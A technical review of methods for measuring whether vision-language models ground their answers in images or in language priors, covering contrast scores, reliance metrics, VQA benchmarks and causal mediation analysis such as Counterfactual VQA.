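# Measuring whether multimodal model claims rest on the evidence or on language priors

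## What a multimodal model can answer from

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives an image and answers in text. People use these models to read charts and documents, describe photographs and, increasingly, comment on medical scans. An answer can rest on the image. It can also rest on the question, because the wording and the model's training often make one answer likely even without the image. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to tell the two apart.

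*Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) introduces its method with a photograph of green bananas and the question "What colour are the bananas?" The wording alone suggests "yellow", so a model that answers "green" has very probably used the photograph, and one that answers "yellow" has probably not used it, or not enough. If the photograph shows ripe bananas instead, "yellow" is correct, but the model would also have answered "yellow" without a photograph. An observer therefore can't tell from the correct answer whether the model used the photograph.

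### From pixels to a word

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba (Qwen, 2025), consists of a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network called a merger that connects them. The encoder divides the photograph into small patches and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. The merger compresses every 2×2 block of these vectors into one vector, called an image token, which has the length that the language model uses internally.

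*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the older Qwen2.5-VL puts image vectors into the language model's context in the same way as token embeddings, the vectors that stand for pieces of text. The language model then processes the picture and the words as one sequence. At each layer, it updates the vector at each position with information from earlier positions, a process called attention. The vector at the last position, where the answer will begin, can therefore carry information from both the banana patches and the word "bananas".

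The model turns this last vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Such a score is a logit. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary. The sum cancels when two words are compared, so

p(green) / p(yellow) = e^(z_green − z_yellow),

where z is the logit. A lead of 2 for "green" makes it about 7.4 times as probable as "yellow". Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, use this difference between two colour words as their basic measurement, and it has an obvious attraction: it can move a long way while the top answer stays the same. But a logit is a single number. Nothing in it records how much came from the patches and how much from the wording.

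Some current models receive the image at more than one point. Qwen3-VL receives it at the input, and also adds features from three levels of its vision encoder to the language model's internal vectors in its first three layers, following a design called DeepStack. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry point determines the answer. In each of 128 edits, they recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, then gave the blue version to one entry point and the original to the other. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers about the object changed when only the deeper layers received the blue version, against 5% when only the input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of answers changed when only the input received the blue version, and none changed when only the deeper layers did. In ordinary use both entry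 points receive the same photograph, so even when a model does use the image, its accuracy doesn't show which entry point its answers depend on.

### The prior and the picture

The language prior is what a model would tend to answer from the wording of the question and its training, without the image. It comes partly from the order of training. Qwen built Qwen3-VL on language models it had already trained. It first trained only the merger, which connects the vision encoder to the language model, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar material, keeping the other two parts frozen. It then trained all three together. The language model had therefore probably learned to associate bananas with yellow before it was trained with any images.

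In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how strong a language prior is. They run the model on the text alone, then divide the probability of its preferred answer by the sum of that probability and the correct answer's probability. If the model gives "yellow" 0.8 and the correct answer, "green", 0.1, the score is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. When the preferred answer is wrong, a score near 0.5 means that the wording hardly favours it over the correct one.

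Priors also differ between models, which many test designers have ignored. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that agreement between models on the expected answer was below 80%. They therefore first ask each model every question without the image and treat its answer as its prior.

The language prior can help a model as well as mislead it. Niu and colleagues separate a useful part, which leads the model to answer a "what colour" question with a colour, from a harmful part, which associates bananas with yellow. Without the useful part, a model asked what colour a banana is might answer "fruit".

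Visual evidence is the information in the supplied image that bears on the answer. Fang and colleagues give the example of a beach photograph with the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The text suggests volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. A model that fills in "volleyball" may have followed the wording or used the wrong part of the picture. In this report, grounding means that the answer depends on the relevant visual evidence, not just on anything in the image.

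To separate the prior from the evidence, researchers use conflict images, which contradict the usual answer. The green bananas are a natural example. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made 575 more by changing the hue of everyday objects while keeping their texture and shading, turning a strawberry blue, for example. When asked about "this" strawberry, three models of about 7 billion parameters named the displayed colour 82–84% of the time. When asked about "most" strawberries, which calls for general knowledge, they were right 84–87% of the time with ordinary images but only 38–47% with recoloured ones. The image overrode the prior even when the prior would have given the right answer. Lietzow and colleagues found the same effect using "here" and "usually" versions of the question. On recoloured images, accuracy on the "usually" version fell to between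 18% and 56% across five models.

Results on counting suggest that language priors are still a problem, though results on colour alone might not show it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. The leading models of the time averaged 17% accuracy when asked to count. Ma and colleagues collected 4,500 questions about rare but mostly real scenes. They found that priors about physical properties such as colour, the kind tested by the banana example, were the easiest for an image to override, and scientific and mathematical expectations were the hardest.

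The newer models in that last study do better but still have the problem. Ma and colleagues looked only at questions where a model's no-image answer was wrong, then supplied the image. GPT-5.5 kept its wrong answer 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%. Each question had four options, so some of this could be coincidence, but probably not most of it. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 30% of these questions with the image, so nearly nine in ten of its errors repeated the answer it had given without it. If its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third would have. (The rate expected from coincidence is surely higher than a third, because the wrong options are not equally tempting.) Ma and colleagues also conclude that scale does not fix the problem, but in their overall figures for all six open model families, the largest model kept its wrong answer clearly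 less often than the smallest.

### Why accuracy could not settle it

Models' reliance on language priors first became apparent in visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering free-form questions about images. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first large dataset for the task, with about 205,000 photographs and three questions for each. The best model scored 58%, and a version that received only the question scored 50%. People scored 83% with the image and 41% without it, so seeing the image added 42 points for people but only about 8 for the model. Without the image, the model outscored people, presumably because it had learned patterns in the dataset as well as facts about the world. Agrawal and colleagues noted that a model could answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's color without using the picture.

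Some of those habits were extreme. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. This last figure is high because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs, and people rarely ask about an object such as a clock tower unless it is in the picture.

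An accuracy score cannot separate answers read from the image from answers supplied by the prior, as a crude model shows. Suppose a system reads the image correctly on a share s of questions and otherwise falls back on its prior, which is right with probability g. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)g, a single measurement that depends on two unknowns. A score of 60% could come from a system that reads the image on 60% of questions and has a prior that is never right, or from one that reads the image on 32% and has a prior that, like the answer "tennis", is right about 41% of the time.

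Comparing a model's answers to the same question across many images gave a better view of whether it used the image. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined 263 questions that each occurred with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, an early model gave the same answer for at least half the images. On questions where it repeated an answer for just over half the images, its accuracy was 56%, slightly above its 54% overall. For example, "What covers the ground?" appeared in the dataset only with snowy scenes, so a model that always answered "snow" was always right.

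Two repairs followed. Both are now dated, but later tests use the same logic. Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by adding a second image to questions. Workers saw 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it must get at least one wrong. Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have been enough, since a model could still exploit the link between a particular question and its usual answer. When models trained on the old data were tested on the new data, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 48% to 41% and the best model's from 60% to 54%. One of the stronger models gave both images in a pair the same answer 60% of the time.

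The balancing was incomplete because workers found no suitable partner image for 22% of questions. One of these required a picture of a banana that was not yellow. Ordinary photographs mostly show what is common in the world, so a collection of them is biased towards the same answers.

A second weakness was that training and test questions in VQA v2 still had similar answers, so a model could gain accuracy from a learned prior. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* with VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped the existing questions by opening words and answer, then placed each group in either the training set or the test set. For example, "tennis" might be the most common answer to sport questions in the training set, and "skiing" the most common in the test set. In the version built from VQA v2, the best model's accuracy dropped from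 60% to 36% and a question-only model's from 43% to 16%. Two other models swapped places in the ranking, so the old scores had been misleading about which model was better as well as how good each one was.

VQA-CP depends on control over what a model learns from. Nobody has that control when testing a finished model like Qwen3-VL, which had more than two trillion tokens of multimodal training. The old ambiguity also remains. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, and four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. However, how much accuracy a model keeps depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions drawn from 21 existing datasets, and accuracy fell from 40–69% with the image to 5–9% without it.

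### Three questions and four ways to measure

People who ask whether a model "really saw" the picture may mean any of three things. The first is whether the answer depends on the image, so that bananas of a different color would have changed it. The second is whether the answer is true of the image, which is a separate question because a model can guess "yellow" correctly without using the photo or misread a photo it did use. The third is whether the model truthfully reports the basis for its answer, or writes "as the photo shows" when the photo had no effect on it.

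Models sometimes answer questions about an image without having one. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had never supplied, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 recent models on scientific questions with the images removed, and the models explicitly noted the missing image in 9.2% of responses. Researchers disagree about how much a model's dependence on the evidence bears on its honesty.

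Most of the technical work concerns dependence, and it takes four forms. The first compares the model's answers with the image present and with it removed or replaced, and treats the difference as the image's contribution. The second draws a causal graph of the paths from image and question to answer, and subtracts the effect of the question alone. The third copies internal states from one run of the network into another to find the components that carry visual information to the answer. The fourth divides credit for the answer between the image and the question, including any part that arises only when both are present.

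## Comparing answers with and without the image

The simplest way to find out whether a photograph affected an answer is to ask the question again without it. If the wording, settings and model stay the same, any difference between the answers is due to the photograph or to random variation between runs. Because this is a controlled experiment, it is a better basis for a causal claim than most tests of AI models. The tester doesn't need a theory of how the model combines the image and the question, or access to the model's internals.

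The method works on closed models, which outsiders can query but not inspect. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 85 visual puzzles on which people average 96%. GPT-5.5 solved 9 with the images and 2 without them, so it could rarely find the answer from the wording alone. The same check works for video. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered 31% of roughly 263,000 video questions correctly without the video. Under the same condition, that model and two others, from Alibaba and Google, all failed on the same 55% of the questions, which suggests that whether the video is needed depends more on the question than on the model.

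A single run without the image can mislead, though. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports three attempts at each of 522 visual tasks with the images withheld. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. Many questions had two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. A tester who ran the check only once would have mistaken lucky guesses for evidence that the question alone revealed the answer.

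### The contrast score

A tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't have to wait for an answer to flip. The contrast score of an answer a, given an image I and a question q, is

log p(a | I, q) − log p(a | q).

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.05 as the colour of some bananas when it has no photograph, and 0.60 when it is shown a photograph of the green bananas. The photograph makes "green" twelve times as probable, so the score is ln(0.60/0.05) = ln 12, or about 2.48 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

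The score also has a meaning in information theory. Bayes' rule says that

p(a | I, q) = p(I | a, q) p(a | q) / p(I | q).

Taking logarithms and moving one term across gives

log p(a | I, q) − log p(a | q) = log p(I | a, q) − log p(I | q).

The right-hand side is how much more likely knowing the answer makes this image. Both sides equal the pointwise mutual information between answer and image, given the question. It is zero when the two are independent and positive when they occur together more often than independence would predict. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to split what a small model learns from a larger one into a language part and a visual part. The paper also averages the score over every possible next word, weighted by the word's probability when the model sees the image, to show how much the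 image matters at each point in a long answer.

The identity holds only if the second run gives the true image-free probability, which is the average of p(a | I, q) over all the images that might have accompanied the question. A model run without an image instead produces whatever its training makes likely when a question refers to a missing picture, and that may be a refusal. Ma and colleagues try to prevent refusals by using the same prompt for both runs, with an instruction to guess if no image is visible. Others substitute a blurred or grey picture, and the choice can change the score considerably. The contrast score always measures a difference between two runs, but it approximates mutual information only as well as the second run approximates the average.

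For answers longer than a word, testers usually average the score over the tokens. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, did this for the sentence "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", using a blurred image for the second run. The average was 0.92 with a matching photograph and 0.41 with a cat of another colour. With a dog it was −0.52, because the sentence was less likely with the dog photograph than with the blurred image. Scores for single tokens in their training data also look sensible, at 3.59 for "white", 6.08 for "black" and 0.03 for "the".

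A false answer can also score high. If bad lighting makes green bananas look brown, the photograph will raise the probability of "brown". Researchers have to test separately whether the score can help identify false claims.

The subtraction first became popular as a way to change answers. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on an image and on a distorted copy, then choose each next word y by

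(1 + α) logit(y | image) − α logit(y | distorted image).

This is the ordinary logit plus α times the difference between the two runs. The second term adds much more to words that depend on the picture than to words the model would have produced anyway, such as "surfboards" in a description of a beach. In Leng and colleagues' example, the method removes surfboards from the description of a beach scene that has none.

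Later results are modest. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the share of wrong no-image answers that the model repeated with the image fell from 43% to 39%. Lee and Hwang tried it on the older LLaVA-1.5. The share of captions with invented objects fell from 53% to 50%, but the share of hallucinated answers on another test rose from 71% to 76%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucinations at all. Even if that is right, the score may still be useful as a measurement.

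### When the evidence agrees with the prior

When the same model is shown a photograph of ripe bananas, the probability of "yellow" rises from 0.90 without the image to 0.97 with it. The contrast score is ln(0.97/0.90), about 0.07, which is roughly a thirtieth of the score for "green", even though the model may have read both photographs equally well.

The score could hardly have been higher, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so the score can't exceed −log p(a | q), which here is 0.105. A model that read the photograph perfectly would score at most 0.105 more than one that ignored it and scored 0, a difference too small to detect reliably given the usual noise from rewording a question. A low score can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the image or that the image confirmed the answer the model would have given anyway.

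Part of the problem comes from the scale, and Ma and colleagues reduce it by using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit. They call the change in the log-odds of the correct answer Visual Information Gain. (Lee and Hwang use the same name for the plain contrast score averaged over tokens.) On this scale the green bananas score 3.35 and the yellow ones 1.28, so the gap is much smaller. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) gets a similar benefit by scoring two rival answers in each run and tracking the difference between them, because a photograph of ripe bananas can make "green" far less likely even where it has no room to make "yellow" more likely.

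Unchanged probabilities also don't show that a model ignored the image. If it is already sure of "yellow" without the photograph, it may use the photograph and still end up with the same probabilities. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek et al., 2026) argues more generally that when several cues independently support an answer, removing one may change nothing, so the tester can't tell whether that cue was unused or redundant.

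The standard reply is to test on conflict images such as the green bananas, where a large score is strong evidence that the model used the picture. These tests can show that the model usually follows the picture when it disagrees with the language prior. But a hospital may want to know whether the model's report of a normal scan rests on that scan, and conflict images can't show this because here the scan and the prior agree.

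Meivar and colleagues avoid this problem differently, by choosing a task where no cue is sufficient by itself. They asked models for the size of objects in single photographs ("How tall is this microwave?"). One photograph doesn't determine scale, so a model has to combine what it knows about microwaves with what it sees. The test has 10,482 questions about nine kinds of everyday object and 331 about cluttered real scenes, which the researchers measured with a tape measure. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true size.

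On the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT 5.5 got 36.9% right from the questions alone. The best two of twelve open models got 30.8% with the photographs, and a person got 39.3%. This shows how much general knowledge can help on a task that sounds purely visual, but it doesn't show that the open models ignored the photographs, because the comparison is between different models. On the larger set, the best open model got 43.6%, compared with ChatGPT's 32.4%.

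Comparisons within one model are more useful. The largest Qwen3-VL scored 20.8% on the cluttered scenes without the photograph and 30.8% with it, a gain of 10 points. Meivar and colleagues then asked the same questions with everything greyed out except the object in question, and again with everything greyed out except a different object. This model's accuracy was about 20 points lower when it saw the wrong object than when it saw the right one. Eight of the twelve models had a clear drop. The photograph evidently influenced answers more than the 10-point gain implied, because the model could use its language prior to make up for much of what a missing photograph would have told it, and the full effect appeared only when the image showed the wrong object.

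The agreement problem matters less for choosing training data. A word that the model can predict without the image teaches it little about using images, whatever makes the word predictable. Lee and Hwang scored every image-based example in the training data of several models, kept the 70% with the highest scores, and trained only on the high-scoring tokens within them. LLaVA-1.5 7B was trained on 34% fewer tokens and the 13B version on 79% fewer, and both improved on all eight benchmarks.

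Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing tokens rather than examples. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, the model scored 65.5 after full training, 56.0 with a random 70% of the examples, 57.6 with the top 70% by score, and 66.3 when the low-scoring tokens were removed as well. Lee and Hwang write that selecting examples alone beat full training on all four benchmarks they compared, but their figures show this only for the two hallucination tests. The gain from choosing tokens is decent indirect evidence that the score tracks something real about visual content at the level of words.

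### Scores for whole datasets

Most published measures apply the same subtraction to a whole test set. Zafar, Murali and Vashist define several of these measures for medical questions in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They ran each question with its own image, with a uniform grey image, and with the image from a random other question in the same dataset. Ma and colleagues add two measures that start from the answer each model gives without an image.

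| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Visual Reliance Score | accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with another question's image |
| Blank Drop | accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with a grey one |
| Benefit rate | share of questions the model gets right with the right image and wrong with the swapped one |
| Harm rate | share it gets wrong with the right image and right with the swapped one |
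| Image Sensitivity | share of answers that change when the image is swapped |
| Prior Adherence Rate | among questions where the no-image answer is wrong, the share where the model repeats it with the image |
| Visual Information Gain | log-odds of the correct answer with the image minus log-odds without it |

These measures all work on closed models except Visual Information Gain, which needs token probabilities. Ma and colleagues could therefore report it only for their 21 open models.

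The Visual Reliance Score equals the benefit rate minus the harm rate, so it can be low even when the image often changes whether an answer is correct. Zafar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 questions from each of four medical datasets. The right image helped on 26.8% of questions and hurt on 14%, giving a reliance score of 12.7 points, although swapping images changed whether the answer was correct on about four questions in ten.

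The study focuses on training that rewards a model only for correct final answers. Zafar and colleagues compared the original model with two versions trained this way, one on medical text and one on medical images with text. The image-trained version was slightly more accurate than the original (58.8% against 56.5%), but its reliance score was lower (10.0 against 12.7) and it changed its answer less often when the image changed (39.8% against 48.2%). They conclude that the training improved accuracy while weakening the model's use of images.

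The results don't support such a firm conclusion, because a hundred questions are too few to show whether a model uses its images a little or not at all. On PathVQA, a set of questions about microscope slides, the text-trained version scored 65% with the wrong images and 56% with the right ones, but the 95% interval for its reliance score runs from −21 to +5 points. The intervals for the other two versions on this dataset also include zero, and each extends about 12 points either way.

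The results on VQA-RAD, a radiology dataset, are odder. After image training, the reliance score rose from 9 points to 17 while Image Sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. Zafar and colleagues take this as proof that an accuracy-based score can hide a collapse in image use. A more charitable reading is that the trained model changed its answers less often, but mainly on questions where the right answer depended on the image. Per 100 questions, it changed 29 answers and had a net loss of 17 correct ones, so at least 17 of the 29 changes (59%) went from right to wrong when the image was swapped. For the original model, the figure is at most 26 of 43 (60%). The agreement problem also applies here, with a second image in place of the prior. A model that reads scans well *should* often keep its answer after a swap, because for a question such as "Is the liver normal?" the two scans may well call for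 the same answer.

Ma and colleagues avoid this in their test, ViSiP-Bench, by excluding from the Prior Adherence Rate any question that a model answers correctly without the image. This check is necessary because one small model's default answer for the colour of a dolphin was "pink", so a photograph of a pink dolphin did not contradict its prior.

Among the open models, Prior Adherence Rates ran from 30% to 72%, and average Visual Information Gain from 2.8 to 12.8. The gains are hard to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 10.6, which means that the image multiplied the odds of the correct answer by about 40,000. Gains can be this large because models often give the options they reject a probability very close to zero. Using log-odds removes the ceiling on the contrast score, but log-odds are extremely sensitive to changes near zero. A rise from one in a million to one in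 a hundred thousand adds roughly as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, though only the second could matter to a user.

Both measures also improve when training damages the model's prior. Ma and colleagues tested a training method that penalises answers the model gives to an empty image. It lowered the Prior Adherence Rate from 43% to 32% and nearly doubled the Visual Information Gain, from 10.6 to 19.8. But accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a demanding test of reasoning with images, fell from 56% to 42%, and the number of ViSiP questions the model got right without the image rose from 147 to 385, a sign that its prior was becoming random. Their own method, which uses no images and trains the model on true sentences about rare things, raised the gain almost as much without these losses. A higher gain can therefore come from a change in the model's knowledge, not only from a change in how it processes images.

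### Dependence mixed with ability

Another weakness of comparing accuracy with and without the image is that the difference is small for a model that can't read the image, even on questions that nobody could answer without it. Singla and colleagues provide a clear example. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder versions of the original questions for their 540 images, three based partly on existing questions and one written from the image alone. They tested eleven models with the images and six open models without them. Averaged over the four versions, the images raised accuracy by 16 to 45 points, depending on the model.

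Adding the images raised accuracy less on the version written from the image alone than on the original questions, although that version should depend on the image most. The gain fell from 61 points to 38 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 45 to 7 for Phi-4 Multimodal. Without the images, the six models got only 2–4% of this version right, but the questions had also become harder to answer with them. They were harder to write too, and human reviewers corrected 43% of the draft answers. With the images, Singla and colleagues report 10–16% for open models and 27–38% for proprietary ones on these questions, but Qwen3.5-9B got 42%, the best result of all eleven models.

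Dividing the two accuracies instead of subtracting them doesn't solve this. Asadi and colleagues divided accuracy without images by accuracy with them and found ratios from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top. The ratio doesn't account for chance. On a test with four options, a model that learns nothing from the wording still gets about 25% by guessing. If it gets 50% with the images, the ratio is 50%, even though all of its improvement over guessing came from the images.

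An image can also lower accuracy for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a system that connects images to the language model GLM-5.2. Including the images raised accuracy by 24 points on questions about spatial relations but lowered it by 14 on questions about which of two surfaces reflects more light, where reasoning about the picture led the model away from a good guess. On tasks with several images, the gain was only 2 points, and nearly half the responses contained no usable answer, compared with under 2% when the images were missing. The small gain on those tasks reflects long inputs disrupting the output more than how the model weighs the images.

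### Which part of the image

A large, genuine difference between the scores shows only that something in the image mattered, while grounding requires that the *relevant* part did. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Seeing without Looking* using POPE, a popular test of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Seven open models scored 94–98% with the photographs and 50–57% without them, where guessing gives 50%. This comparison alone suggests that nearly all of their success depended on the image.

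Lan and colleagues then deleted a random three-quarters of the image tokens, which reduced the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3%. Next they took photographs containing the object and blacked out exactly its pixels. The models answered "yes" 93–99% of the time before this change and 67–94% of the time after it. The blacked-out shape can reveal the object, so this result alone doesn't prove much. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, which hides its outline, lowered the figure to 44–84%. Finally, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The right answer was now always "no", but six models answered "yes" to 27–63% of the questions. A kitchen apparently makes a model more likely to report a fork, much as the word "bananas" makes it more likely to answer "yellow". Because the kitchen is part of the picture, removing the whole picture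 also removes this bias, and the simple comparison counts the bias as visual evidence.

The probabilities were more informative than the answers. Lan and colleagues found that log p(yes) − log p(no) shrank under every one of these changes, even when the model still answered "yes". The models had detected the loss of the object, but often too weakly to change the answer.

*Look Where It Counts* (2026) tests for this directly with a more precise contrast. Both runs include an image, but one shows the region that bears on the answer and the other shows an irrelevant region. A token's score is positive only if the relevant region made it more likely. The method also separates grounding from confidence, because when a model is very sure of a wrong answer, the relevant region will raise that answer's probability only slightly or lower it. In the fork example, the method would compare the patch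 of table where the fork lies with another patch of the same kitchen.

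## Splitting the effect along a causal graph

Comparing answers with and without an image gives one number for everything the image changed. Other methods are meant to divide an effect by the route it takes through the model. For example, the question "What colour are the bananas?" can make "yellow" likely by association, and it can also determine which part of the photograph the model uses. Both are effects of the question, but only the first is a language bias. The tools for separating these routes come from mediation analysis, a field of medical statistics.

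### Direct and indirect effects

Smoking may cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure and partly in other ways. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that without special assumptions, a trial can't separate the two parts of the effect by randomising the exposure alone, even if every participant spends time both exposed and unexposed. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, credit the 1992 paper with the quantity that most later work uses, which is the effect smoking would have if something blocked its effect on blood pressure.

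Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gave general definitions that work even when effects don't simply add up. One of the examples is a drug that causes headaches. A certain patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Let x mean taking the drug and x* not taking it. M(x) and M(x*) are the amounts of aspirin the patient takes in each case, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the effects are:

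| Effect | What changes | Formula | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | the drug, and the aspirin follows | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | the drug, while aspirin stays at its untreated level | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | the aspirin, while the patient is on the drug | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)) | 1 |
| Natural indirect effect | the aspirin, while the patient is off the drug | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | 0 |

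The total indirect effect is the total effect minus the natural direct effect, so it and the natural direct effect always add up to the total effect. The natural direct and natural indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, though Pearl shows that they do in linear models. In the drug and aspirin example, both are zero even though the treatment works, because the drug and the aspirin interact.

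In a controlled direct effect, the experimenter picks the level of the mediator. For this patient, the effect is 1 with aspirin and 0 without. "Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had without the treatment, and much of what follows depends on whether a method keeps the mediator at that value.

The natural direct effect is hard to measure in medicine because it requires treating a patient while holding their aspirin intake at the level they would have chosen without treatment. Pearl points out that researchers can rarely test the same person under both conditions. With a neural network, they can run the same input as often as they like and overwrite any internal value between runs, but they still have to decide which value is the mediator and whether their causal graph is right.

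### Counterfactual VQA

Niu and colleagues applied these definitions to visual question answering. Their graph has four variables: the question Q, the image V, the answer A, and K, which is what the model derives from the question and image together. Arrows run from Q to A, from V to A, and from both inputs through K to A. The direct arrow from Q to A represents the language bias.

They then built a model in the shape of the graph. It has three branches, each of which gives every candidate answer a score. One branch receives only the question, one only the image, and one both. A fusion function h combines the three scores, z_q, z_v and z_k, into a final score Z. The simpler of their two versions is

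Z(q, v, k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other version, called harmonic, multiplies σ(z_q), σ(z_v) and σ(z_k) to get a product P and takes log(P/(1 + P)). During training, the combined score, the question branch and the image branch each have to predict the right answer. The question branch never receives an image, so it can learn only the language prior.

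An asterisk marks a missing input. A branch can't compute anything from a missing input, so Niu and colleagues replace its score with a constant c, the same for every answer, which amounts to a blind guess. The effects are then

- total effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q*, v*, k*)
- natural direct effect of the question = Z(q, v*, k*) − Z(q*, v*, k*)
- total indirect effect = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v*, k*)

An ordinary model picks the answer with the highest Z(q, v, k). Counterfactual VQA picks the one with the largest total indirect effect.

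In the green bananas example, let the score be the model's score for "green" minus its score for "yellow". Suppose the full run gives +1 and the question alone gives −2. No input must give 0, since a blind guess favours neither colour. The total effect is +1 − 0 = +1. The direct language effect is −2 − 0 = −2, a push towards "yellow". The indirect effect is +1 − (−2) = +3.

Both rules give "green" here, so the subtraction changes only the margin. It can change the answer when the visual evidence is weaker. If the photograph is dim and the full run gives −1, an ordinary model answers "yellow", but the indirect effect is −1 − (−2) = +1, so Counterfactual VQA answers "green". A photograph of ripe bananas might give −3 in the full run, which makes the indirect effect −1, and the answer is still "yellow". If a model ignores the photograph altogether, the full run gives −2, the same as the question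 alone, and the indirect effect is 0.

This is a with-and-without comparison like those in the previous section. In Niu and colleagues' model, the branch that combines question and image outputs the constant c whenever either input is missing. Removing the photograph therefore blocks K automatically, and Z(q, v*, k*) is the model's score without a photograph. The graph adds a definition of the no-image run. In an ordinary vision-language model, a question without a picture goes through the same network as a question with one. In Niu and colleagues' model, it goes through a branch that receives only questions, and the rest of the model contributes a constant.

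The name "indirect effect" is also misleading, because the subtraction leaves in the image's direct path to the answer. An answer can have a large indirect effect because the model combined the question with the image, or because the image makes that answer likely whatever the question is.

### What the subtraction achieved

The results are now dated, but they were good for their time. With the standard UpDn model as the base, the harmonic version raised accuracy from 39.74% to 49.74% on VQA-CP v2, the dataset whose usual answers differ between training and test. Accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 went from 63.48% to 63.73%, so the method improved on VQA-CP v2 without getting more ordinary questions wrong.

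Most of those ten points come from how the model was trained, though, rather than from the causal subtraction. Niu and colleagues also trained the three-branch model and then tested it with only the combined branch, as earlier methods did. It reached 47.97%, up from 37.69% in their own rerun of UpDn. Presumably the question branch had learned much of the prior during training, which left less of it for the combined branch to learn. Subtracting the language effect added another 1.8 points.

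The subtraction had a larger effect with the simpler fusion function. Accuracy rose from 47.29% to 53.55%, but nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, which went from 72% to 91%, while questions with numerical answers stayed near 13%. VQA-CP favours any method that penalises the training prior, and on a yes/no question, moving away from one answer means moving to the other. Such a gain is therefore weak evidence that the model interprets images better. However, this version scored 63.54% on VQA v2, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had merely learned to contradict its prior.

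### Keeping the useful part of the prior

Niu and colleagues objected that earlier methods removed the useful context a prior supplies along with its bias. RUBi, the method closest to theirs, trains with a question branch and discards it at test time. This corresponds to the natural indirect effect in the table above, with the question's direct path switched off. The total indirect effect keeps that path on in both runs, which is meant to preserve the context.

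Some examples fit this account. RUBi tended to answer yes or no when asked whether something was large or small, apparently because the question began with "is this", and it often answered "none" to questions beginning "what kind". Counterfactual VQA gave more specific answers, such as "wood" and "frisbee". Switching RUBi from one indirect effect to the other raised its accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 47.11% to 54.69% and lowered its accuracy on VQA v2 by 0.6 points.

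RUBi's formula shows why this might work. The combined score is z_k · σ(z_q), so the total indirect effect is (z_k − c) · σ(z_q). The question branch gives "fruit" a very low score as an answer to a colour question, so σ(z_q) is close to zero and "fruit" gets almost no indirect effect, whatever the photograph shows. But σ(z_q) is also larger for "yellow" than for "green", so the formula can't keep the context without keeping some of the bias.

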